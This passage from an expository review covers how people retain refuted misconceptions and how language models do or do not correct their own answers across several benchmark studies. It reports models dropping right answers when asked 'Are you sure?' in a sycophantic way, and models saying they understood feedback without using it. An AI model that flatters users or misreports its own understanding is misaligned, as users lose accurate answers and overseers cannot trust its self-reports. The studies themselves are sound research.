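Physicists got almost a fifth of the harder statements in their own field wrong. The harder physics statements produced more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus and in the middle frontal gyrus on both sides. The researchers had also expected more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, but that region responded to the harder biology statements and not to the harder physics ones.

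Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists were inhibiting naive ideas, and warn that this is a *reverse inference*, meaning that they reason back from activity in a region to the mental process behind it. Such an inference is weak for the same reason that a positive medical test can be weak evidence of a disease. Suppose a region is active in 90% of tasks that need inhibition and 45% of tasks that do not, and that a quarter of all tasks need it. (These numbers are invented.) When the region is active, the chance that the person is inhibiting something is

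(0.25 × 0.90) / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.45) = 0.225 / 0.5625 = 0.40

These frontal regions have several functions. The middle frontal gyrus, for example, is also active in working memory and task switching. In *Linking neuroscientific research on decision making to the educational context*, Potvin, Turmel and Masson (2014) scanned 22 students with little knowledge of science as they judged circuits. They found that the anterior cingulate cortex was more active when the students said they were unsure of their answers. Harder questions also take longer, and a region that is active for longer can produce a bigger signal whatever its function.

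A more direct test gave evidence against the inhibition account. Blood speeds up where a vessel narrows, because the same volume has to get through a smaller opening, but most people expect it to slow down, as cars do where a road narrows. *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders* (Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues, 2020) compared 20 students who understood this with 27 who did not. Those who understood showed no more activity in any brain region than the others, and they were no slower on films of narrowed vessels than on films of ordinary ones. Some of their frontal areas responded more to blood slowing in a narrow vessel than to blood flowing steadily in an ordinary one. But much the same areas responded when blood changed speed for no reason in an ordinary vessel, where there was no misconception to inhibit, so these areas may simply respond when something looks wrong.

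A null result from 47 people cannot rule out a modest effect, and the right answer may have become automatic because the students saw the same problem dozens of times. But Versteeg and colleagues say that most earlier comparisons of people with and without a misconception, including the one by Masson and colleagues, found no significant difference in the inhibition regions after correction for the number of places tested. A scan tests thousands of places, so some will seem active by chance. In the study of physicists, the frontal differences survived this correction when the researchers combined physics and biology, but they used a looser standard for physics alone.

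An expert's mistake may also come from training. Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023), in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, asked 953 people with different amounts of training which of two objects would land first, with or without air. Some misconceptions lost influence with training, but others gained it, and physics teachers seemed to cultivate some of them. Students learn from Galileo that heavy and light objects fall together, and often apply this where there is air. But in air, the heavier of two balls of the same size lands first, as children expect. Even the answer key of a 1983 diagnostic test wrongly listed "at the same time" as correct.

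The physicists' delays are therefore better evidence than the scans that something interferes with their judgement, but neither identifies what it is, and the physicists might not be able to either. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research*, say that experts cannot report such interference, so interviews and questionnaires will miss it. If so, the interference differs from the persistent illusions that philosophers describe. Gould could report that the wrong answer to the Linda problem still appealed to him, whereas a physicist may hesitate for half a second over a statement that never looks true to her.

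### Information that people know to be false

The errors in the experiments so far took years to form, but an error formed in minutes can also persist after it is refuted. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10. Then they explained that they had made up these scores in advance. The students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than those given low scores did. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*.

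One plausible explanation is that people had already found reasons for their score. A student who has just heard that she is good at judging the notes may recall that friends confide in her, or that she reads a lot of novels. The debriefing discredits the score, but she does read a lot of novels, and that still seems like a reason to think she would be good at judging the notes.

In a second experiment, the researchers also told some students about belief perseverance and how it might affect them. This generally removed the false self-assessments, though it is less clear why. The students may have reconsidered their reasons, or they may have worked out what the researchers wanted and adjusted their ratings to match.

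In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. The participants then answered indirect questions, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many of them mentioned the paint and the gas even though they could recall the correction, a result known as the *continued influence effect*.

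The false message about paint and gas kept influencing participants because it explained the fire. Just having paint and gas in mind was not enough to produce the effect. Participants who read the correction immediately relied on the paint as much as those who read it later, after more time to draw conclusions from it. This suggests that the effect does not come from people failing to track down all the conclusions they drew before the correction.

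Replacing the explanation worked better than only withdrawing it. When participants also read that investigators had found arson materials, they relied on the paint and gas much less. A correction alone gives people no other cause for the fire, so when someone asks them about the explosions, the discredited cause is the only one they have. Participants may just have had a better answer to give, so this result doesn't show that the new explanation deleted the old one.

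A participant who accepts that the closet was empty and then blames its contents has a suppressed error in the full sense. The answer is less of a mistake if the participant doubts the correction, as someone who reads two conflicting messages reasonably may, or wonders why anyone mentioned paint at all. If Johnson and Seifert had asked only what was in the closet, they could have concluded that the correction had worked. Indirect questions can show that someone is still using a false claim, and people in a hurry can return to a mistake that they avoid when they have time to think. A delay before a right answer is weaker evidence of a suppressed error, because the person has not made the wrong inference.

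### Whether people keep the old idea or rebuild it

Many psychologists have held that learning science destroys a learner's earlier theory by restructuring its concepts. According to Susan Carey, learners split some concepts and merge others. For example, a child with a single idea of heaviness comes to distinguish weight from density. Michelene Chi holds that learners move a concept into a different category, as when they come to think of heat as a process instead of a substance. On either account, learners should no longer be able to use the old theory, because they no longer have its concepts. Young and Shtulman compare this to remodelling a house, which erases the original layout.

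On the *coexistence* view, the learner has both theories. In Stellan Ohlsson's version, people learn a new theory separately, notice that it overlaps with the old one, and come to rely on whichever is more useful. Shtulman and Valcarcel favour this account, partly because it predicts that the old theory will lose influence as people use the new one. They grant that Carey and Chi could amend their models, but say that Carey and Chi would then have to explain how the same person's concept of heat can mean different things in different tasks.

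A simpler defence of restructuring is that the old theory may be gone while the appearances that produced it remain. The sun still appears to cross the sky, and air still feels like nothing. A person in a hurry may answer from these appearances and so make the childhood mistake anew, without having stored it. This would explain the delays and the hasty mistakes just as well as coexistence does.

Asking related questions might help show whether an old mistake comes from a surviving theory or from a simple association. If someone answering under time pressure says the sun is alive, researchers could ask her, under the same pressure, whether it grows and whether it needs food. Answering yes to both would suggest that she still has something like a theory, whereas a simple association between movement and life would produce only the first mistake. Researchers have asked questions of this kind,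 but they have mostly averaged the answers instead of checking whether each person's mistakes fit together.

A better test would record which mistakes each child makes, then measure the same people's delays as adults. If people store their old theories, they should be slower on the points they once got wrong than on equally tempting points they always got right. If they rebuild the errors from appearances, their history should make little difference. The experiments with adults did not have such records. Shtulman and Valcarcel, for instance, relied on studies of other children to decide what their students had once believed.

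## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answer

To test intrinsic self-correction, researchers save a model's first answer, ask the same model to review it, and compare its answers before and after the review. These studies measure correction within a single interaction, as *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out, so they can't show that a correction carries over to other conversations.

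### Early gains and the answer key

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model answers, writes feedback on its answer, revises the answer, and repeats the cycle. Their results suggested that a model could improve its answers without tools or human help.

Later that year Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer reasoning problems, criticise their answers and then correct them, without telling the models whether the answers were wrong. Accuracy did not improve, and it often fell.

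Some earlier experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop. The software asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, so right answers were never revised. This sets the damage rate in the revision formula to zero, so accuracy can only rise. Suppose a program answers four-choice questions at random and picks again from the remaining options whenever the key shows that it was wrong. Its accuracy starts at 25% and reaches 100% after at most three revisions, without any reasoning.

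A prompt's wording can also contain information about the right answer. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a published prompt that included a sentence telling the model it had failed the task. They had to delete the sentence because a model reviewing its own work would have no way of knowing this.

### Tasks on which review helps

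More recent studies find that review does help on some tasks. Stav and colleagues saw the clearest gains on satisfiability problems. Such a problem lists conditions, such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C", and asks for a choice of true or false for each letter that meets all of them. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going down the list. (Here, A and C true and B false will do.)

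On these problems, reviewing their own answers removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average. Accuracy rose from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large and from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each task in a hard reasoning benchmark on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it needed. Models gained more from review on tasks rated higher for ease of checking (a rank correlation of 0.65) and for reasoning (0.54). They gained little or nothing on tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film.

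Reviewing its own clues made Claude Haiku 4.5 score slightly worse in Codenames, a word game where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. The model replaced its clue on about 99% of turns, so it was not using the review to separate good clues from bad ones.

Some of the gains may come from the extra text a second pass gives the model to reason in, rather than from finding errors. Stav and colleagues did not compare a second pass with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as solving a problem several times and taking the most common answer.

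*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which applies several correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. One method is chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts an answer, then writes and answers questions that check the draft. On school mathematics problems, this method raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step, with no review, raised it to 92.0%.

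The results were different on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered average accuracy, while Self-Refine raised it from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting accuracy is suspiciously low, because GPQA is normally a four-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, and three of the models began below 10%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that the scorers could read only after revision.

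Tie and colleagues also measured repair and damage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-verification. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the model repaired 52.1% of its wrong answers and damaged 6.7% of its right ones. On GPQA it did worse on both counts, repairing 31.6% and damaging 8.1%. Review still helped more on GPQA, because the model's baseline accuracy was 32% there and 88% on HotpotQA, which left more wrong answers to repair. With these figures, the revision formula gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and about 0.2 points on HotpotQA.

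### Right answers that review overturns

Zhang and colleagues asked nine models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, then prompted them with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Every model became less accurate. Results for six of the nine are shown here.

| Model | First accuracy | Accuracy after review | Right answers damaged | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 67.7% |
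| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29.0% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23.1% |

On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so a model can have a respectable repair rate without recognizing its errors. A model that changed its answers at random would have equal repair and damage rates. Llama's rates are fairly close, so its revisions carried little information about which answers were wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it could tell them apart to some extent. But because 84% of its initial answers were right, it needed to be about five times as likely to keep its accuracy from falling.

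When Zhang and colleagues repeated the challenge over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the questions, which is hard to describe as self-correction.

One reason for the damage is that people often ask "Are you sure?" when they think an answer is wrong, so the question sounds like a hint. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer at each layer, and found almost the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) had already reported that asking models to "find problems" led to more wrong answers. With neutral prompts and no randomness in the models' choice of words, all the models tested improved. Some apparent failures of self-criticism may therefore be closer to sycophancy, with the model following what the prompt seems to imply.

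Zhang and colleagues also tested models on simulated household tasks. GPT-4o completed 35% of the tasks on its first attempt. It then reflected on each attempt, started the task again from the beginning, and completed 14%. It failed 77% of the tasks it had previously completed. This figure may overstate how often reflection turned a success into a failure, because if every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, the model would have failed 65% of those tasks the second time anyway.

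In one example, the model had to put two pillows on a sofa and did so. It then wrote that its method had worked and that it should use the method again. On the second attempt it moved one pillow, then repeatedly tried to pick up the other from across the room. The review was correct, but the model failed because it had to do the whole task again.

### Finding an error and fixing it

To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to notice that there is an error, locate it, and fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately. Three older models each attempted 500 of the more complex problems from a school mathematics benchmark, and Li used only the incorrect solutions.

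GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be incorrect, but repaired only 27% when asked to check them and fix any errors. Claude 3 Haiku judged 10% of its wrong solutions to be incorrect, but repaired 29%. A model may repair more errors than it detects because it can reach the right answer by working through the problem again, without identifying what was wrong with its first attempt.

The detection figures are hard to interpret because Li showed the models only incorrect solutions, so a model that labeled every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may have been good at spotting errors, or it may have tended to label solutions incorrect regardless of whether they were. Telling which would require its judgments of correct solutions.

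Li then asked each model to locate its first error and gave it that location as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude's from 29% to 13%, probably because the models often pointed to the wrong step, though Li did not check the locations against a human's. Li claims in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek, made 8 repairs out of 30 with the hint, up from 5.

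DeepSeek was the most accurate model, with 94% of its first answers right, but it had the lowest repair rate without hints, 17%. Li calls this a paradox and suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones make more arithmetic slips. The evidence is weak, because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek made only 30. Its true repair rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. If the pattern is real, it needn't be surprising, since a strong model gets the easy problems right the first time and its remaining errors are on problems it finds hard.

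Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight small models their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, which made diagnosis easier. They asked each model to write a hint that did not reveal the answer, then had it try the question again with that hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were rambling or repetitive.

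They argue that a model that cannot explain its error when shown the answer is unlikely to do so without the answer. This is reasonable for models of this size, but the test also requires the model to write a helpful clue. A student may see exactly where she went wrong and still struggle to write a clue that would have helped her. On the other hand, some of the 4.4 points may come just from having another try.

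### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to recognise it but fail to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by showing models the same error in two places.

In the *external* condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer. In the *internal* condition, the message contains only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the start of the model's own reply. The model continues from there, with nothing to mark the text as someone else's. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 to 2 when it was in the user's message, but ended the reply without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

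Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

It is 0 if the model does equally well in both conditions and 1 if it never recovers from an error in its own reply. (Tsui also sets it to 0 if the model never succeeds in the external condition.) For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer to 89.5% of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 19.0% when it was in the reply, so its blind spot was

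1 − 0.190 / 0.895 ≈ 0.79

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the model corrects very little in either place. On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.1% in one place and 2.0% in the other, which gives a blind spot of 0.89.

The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial ones, like the sum above
- 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake
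- 448 harder mathematics solutions containing mistakes that a language model had really made

The blind spot of 14 non-reasoning models averaged 64.5% over these sets. Tsui found a similar average of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems, and a smaller average of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models can clearly do the arithmetic, so inability does not explain the gap. But the two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as in who seems to have written it. If the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply and may solve the problem from scratch without examining the wrong answer, whereas it can simply stop if the error is in its own finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation.

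Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows how much self-correction depends on whether the model continues. On the school mathematics set, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that the models achieved when the error was in the user's message. However, every text to which Tsui added "Wait" contained an error, so the experiment can't show how often the word would lead models to change correct answers to wrong ones. The results with "Are you sure?" suggest that this might sometimes happen.

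Tsui blames the blind spot on post-training. The example dialogues that developers train models on rarely include self-correction. In five common collections, the median example contained no words or phrases like "wait", "however" and "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than better mathematics. However, part of the fall came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message. On the school mathematics set, its accuracy with the error in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%, but its accuracy with the error in the user's message dropped from 65% to 56%.

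Tsui then tried activation steering on two small models. The *conversational-role direction* is the average difference between the activations at the end of an error in the internal condition and those in the external one (internal minus external). Subtracting a multiple of it while the model processes an error in its own reply should make the model treat the error more like one from a user. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school mathematics set from 2% to 26%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction also worked for Llama on the other two sets, although Tsui had computed it from school mathematics alone.

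At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's reply and then corrected the error, as if the preceding text had been a user's message. The direction may therefore represent whose turn it is at least as much as who made the mistake. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

The blind spot is not a suppressed error, because the error is visible in the reply. It could be a withheld correction, but only if the model detects the error while continuing its own reply. The experiment doesn't show that it does, only that it can correct the error in other circumstances.

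### Why natural errors look so different

Tsui also tested three of the smaller models on their own mistakes. When these mistakes appeared in the user's message, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection of problems. Qwen2.5-7B had corrected 89.5% of the inserted errors in school mathematics but corrected only 6.4% of its own errors in one collection of mathematics problems.

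The main reason is probably selection. Researchers can insert an error into the answer to any problem, including the many that the model usually solves. A natural error occurs only on a problem the model has already failed, and whatever caused that failure, such as a misreading or a missing fact, is likely to cause another.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model can solve 900 of 1,000 problems, and corrects every error in those problems but none in the rest. If researchers insert one error into each problem, the model corrects 90% of them. Now suppose the model answers all 1,000 problems itself. It fails the 100 it cannot solve and makes slips on 5 others. When researchers show it these 105 errors, it corrects only the 5 slips, or just under 5%, even though it is as good at correcting errors as it was in the first test.

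Collections of natural errors also leave out the mistakes that a model corrects before it finishes answering. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a solution and corrects it in the fifth, its final answer is right and nobody records an error. The natural errors in Tsui's test were all ones the model had left uncorrected, so its accuracy in the internal condition was zero by definition and the blind-spot formula was useless.

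Some of the natural errors came from much harder mathematics problems. When Tsui removed the olympiad-level problems, the correction rates for natural errors rose only to between 10% and 13%, so those problems explain only a small part of the gap.

Tsui concludes that the 64.5% figure applies to a controlled comparison and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The models could have caught at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the natural errors. They may have been unable to catch the rest, or they may have needed a clearer request. Tsui's messages only presented the wrong solution, whereas Li told models to check each step, and they repaired 17% to 29% of their own errors. Li also used different models and problems, so the instruction may not explain the difference.

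### Whether reasoning models differ

Reasoning models are language models trained, often with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their chains of thought contain many phrases such as "Wait, let me check." In Tsui's experiments, these models had a small or negative blind spot. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of school mathematics problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when the error was in the user's message.

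Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models recover from an error partway through a solution, before giving an answer. Each of seven models wrote roughly the first hundred words of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for instance by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text. The researchers repeated the test with openings written by a different model.

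In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The altered text gave the rate as 1.5 times, and Llama-3.3-70B first calculated with that figure. It then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate. It did not always correct such errors in school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy with no error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
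| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely. The larger ordinary models recovered in over a third of cases, so they can correct themselves to some extent without training as reasoning models. Small ordinary models rarely recovered. QwQ did well only when continuing its own text. Silver and colleagues noticed that another model's style often kept QwQ from starting its usual checks, which suggests that its training had tied checking to a style of writing.

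These errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones. Many contradicted the wording of the problem, so the model could find them by rereading it. Rereading helps less when the model has misunderstood the problem, because it may make the same mistake again.

Experiments with planted errors also do not show how often reflection changes a wrong answer in an ordinary chain of thought. A model may write "Wait", repeat its calculation, get the same wrong number and continue, so counting such words cannot distinguish corrections from confirmations. Measuring the effect of reflection requires comparing the answer the model would give before each reflection with the answer it would give afterwards.

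The yes-or-no questions at least show how reasoning models handle their natural errors when asked to review a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 (8% against 29%), but it also corrected far fewer wrong answers (23% against 60%). Yang and colleagues call the ability to keep right answers *confidence* and the ability to correct wrong ones *critique*. R1 was somewhat better at choosing which answers to change, but most of its advantage came from changing fewer of them.

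Tie and colleagues report that reasoning models gain little from further review, and suggest that this is because they already correct themselves as they write. But their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which Tsui does not count as a reasoning model, and QwQ, which is a reasoning model, improved considerably on most of their datasets. Stav and colleagues did find only small gains for their strongest models, Google's Gemini Pro series, whose scores rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on one set of hard reasoning problems. Built-in checking could explain this, but so could selection, because the errors that remain after a strong model has checked its work are mostly ones it has already failed to catch.

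## Experiments in which a model is told what is wrong

A model reviewing its own answer may fail to correct an error because it does not notice it. Researchers can rule out this explanation by truthfully telling the model that its answer is wrong, and they can also explain the mistake or supply the right answer. If the model still does not correct the error, there must be another reason.

### Ten rounds of hints

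Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tried to give models nearly all the help possible short of the answer. A *solver* model attempts a question, and software checks its answer against the key. If the answer is wrong, a *feedback model* comments on the attempt. The feedback model can see the right answer and, for some question sets, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its context. This continues until it is right or has had ten rounds.

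Comments were not supposed to reveal the answer, so the software replaced it with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in full, but left the intermediate steps in. If a comment told the solver to add 17 and 25, masking the 42 would conceal very little, so some successes may have required only a final calculation.

The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

- the sentence "The answer is wrong!" and nothing else
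- a comment by the solver itself, after it had seen the right answer
- a comment by another model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same information

The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. They came out between December 2024 and April 2025, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current models.

Better feedback raised accuracy considerably. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, Llama 4 Maverick reached 46.7% when told only that its answers were wrong, and 73.3% when given comments from GPT-4.1 mini. On the GPQA science questions, the figures were 85.9% and 96.5%.

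Jiang and colleagues compare such scores with a *target accuracy*, the score of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. The target is below 100% where some of the feedback was faulty. In effect,

target = final accuracy + (1 − final accuracy) × share of remaining errors that the feedback should have fixed

For example, if a solver finishes at 80% and had good feedback on three-quarters of the questions it still gets wrong, its target is 95%. With the best feedback, the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

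The AIME gap of 15 to 25 points is only about five to seven problems, because AIME 2024 has 30. Maverick started between 20% and 35%, so it corrected roughly 60% or more of its errors. Only wrong answers go back for revision, as in the early self-review experiments that relied on the answer key. This is a legitimate way to test how well models use true objections, but it can't show whether they would have accepted false ones.

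### What "resistance" covers

To find out why some errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, attribute each question that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds to faulty feedback, *feedback resistance* or something else. Two people labelled a sample independently and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. Resistance accounted for 63% to 65% of the remaining errors on MMLU Pro (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects), about 72% on trivia questions, 86% to 100% on GPQA, and all of them on AIME.

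The "resistance" category covers any failure to use clear and accurate feedback, not only a refusal to accept it. A solver that follows a comment and then makes a new mistake would also count. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got above 20% when the task used rules borrowed from base 16. A solver could accept every comment on such a problem and still be unable to carry out the steps.

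The trivia results have a different problem. If a model never learned who painted a picture, even a clear, accurate hint that leaves out the painter's name may not be enough.

Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of resistance in the ordinary sense. The models often stuck to one or two options for round after round, although the context recorded that those options were wrong. The researchers had worried about the opposite, that solvers might succeed by elimination, trying A, then B, then C. GPQA questions usually have four options, so a model could find the answer by elimination without knowing any more science. Yet Maverick left about 14% of the questions unsolved when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" A solver that is wrong ten times on a four-option question must have repeated rejected options at least seven times, unless the scorer could not read some of its answers.

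The researchers then tried to force the solver to give new answers. They raised the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, a little in each round, but this barely helped. They got better results by generating 25 answers, discarding any the solver had already given, and picking one of the rest at random. Even then, the two Llama models they tested stayed below target.

Some explanations for the remaining errors failed. Llama-3.3 was no more resistant to correction on questions about well-known people and things, which it had probably seen more often in training. Errors on problems that needed more steps were not noticeably harder to correct, and different models kept getting different questions wrong.

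The paper changed its position on one explanation. An earlier abstract listed overconfidence among the causes that the researchers had ruled out. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Jiang and colleagues report that a solver's confidence predicts its resistance. They measure confidence by *semantic entropy*. They sample 50 answers to the same prompt, group those that agree, and compute

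H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. The repair rate was near zero where entropy was lowest and between 0.4 and 0.8 where it was higher.

However, the prompt for these samples already included the feedback. Low entropy on an unsolved question therefore means that the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer after receiving feedback. This comes close to describing resistance, so it does little to explain why resistance occurs. Measuring entropy before the feedback would better test whether confidence makes a model harder to correct.

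Jiang and colleagues also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view of the problem. The models answered yes more than 95% and 96% of the time, respectively, but then often failed to use the feedback. Because they nearly always said yes, their answers barely helped predict whether they would correct the error.

### Objections with and without an answer

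A user who objects to an answer often both says that the model is wrong and gives another answer. *Not One Belief*, a study from October 2026, separates the two. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The same 200 conversations then continued with different messages from the user.

| The user's next message | Errors repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
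| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the right answer, does not object | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |

Giving the model the right answer accounted for almost all the repairs. Adding an objection as well repaired only eight more errors, and an objection alone caused far more losses than repairs. The study attributes at least 80% of the losses in the last row to the automatic scoring. Everyday rewordings gave a similar result. "I think it's" followed by the right answer repaired many errors, while "I think you might be off" repaired few.

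The study then focused on the 81 errors that remained after the request to answer again. Asking repeatedly had corrected two of them by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. The fresh chat mentioned earlier corrected none. Giving the right answer in the third turn corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

When the user allowed the model to decline to answer, it declined on 94% of these questions and on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. So it had some information about which answers were unreliable, but declining on that basis would also have lost most of the correct answers.

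Two replications on four models, the largest with 32 billion weights, fixed their methods and criteria in advance. They used between 61 and 230 persistent errors per model. Under the main scoring method, every message that didn't give the answer corrected fewer than 15% of these errors, the threshold the study had set. One such message to Llama-3-8B just reached 15% when the scoring relied on models to read the answers.

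These results are not very surprising for trivia, since someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't produce it after hearing that a guess was wrong. The models were also small, gave short answers, and were not told to reason step by step. The study therefore doesn't show that telling a model it is wrong, without giving the answer, is useless when the model could work the answer out.

On school mathematics, telling a model the right answer corrected 44% of 174 persistent errors, compared with 10% for "Try again." Giving the answer worked less often than it did on trivia, possibly because a model can redo the calculation and get a result that conflicts with the user's answer.

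### How much of this is copying

A model can repeat the user's answer without correcting anything. In *Not One Belief*, 61% to 71% of the repaired answers to the persistent trivia questions repeated the user's answer exactly. On two other sets of questions, the share was 70% to 91% for the Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B.

When a correction is a simple fact, exact repetition of it is hard to interpret. If a man says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a friend tells him it is Canberra, "Canberra" is the right thing for him to say next, whether he has learned the fact or is only being polite. To find out which, one would have to ask him something else, such as where the Australian parliament meets.

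The study also tried giving the answer under another name, as if a user wrote "Samuel Clemens" where the answer key has "Mark Twain". The model corrected 77% of the 69 errors on which this could be tried, and only 49% of the corrected answers copied the name in the message, so the model was evidently doing more than copying text. But it could know that Clemens and Twain were the same man without having any reason to think that he wrote the book in question, so it may still have taken the answer on trust. This seems likely, because the same model gave up 77 of its 119 right answers when a user stated a wrong answer without any argument.

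Mistral-7B copied less, but the scorer inflated its repair rates by giving credit for any reply that contained the right name. The model often restated the user's answer in a longer sentence, sometimes to reject it. Under one wording, its repair rate was 71% with the scorer and 25% when another model graded the replies.

One test came closer to giving the model a reason by including a sentence from a real document in the user's message. A search program had ranked the sentences by how well their words matched the question. Across four models, the best-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, compared with 2% to 12% for the best-ranked sentence without it. The models had to find the answer within the sentence, so this was not simple echoing. However, on questions the models had previously got right twice, sentences without the answer reduced accuracy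 from 100% to between 30% and 78%. The models seem to have used whatever the sentence offered without adequately checking that it answered the question.

In the feedback experiment, Jiang and colleagues masked the answer, the one thing the later study found necessary. The comparison is imperfect because their solvers were larger and received detailed hints, but at least some of the trivia failures that o4-mini classified as resistance were probably failures to recall a fact from hints about it.

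### What users contribute beyond a model's own review

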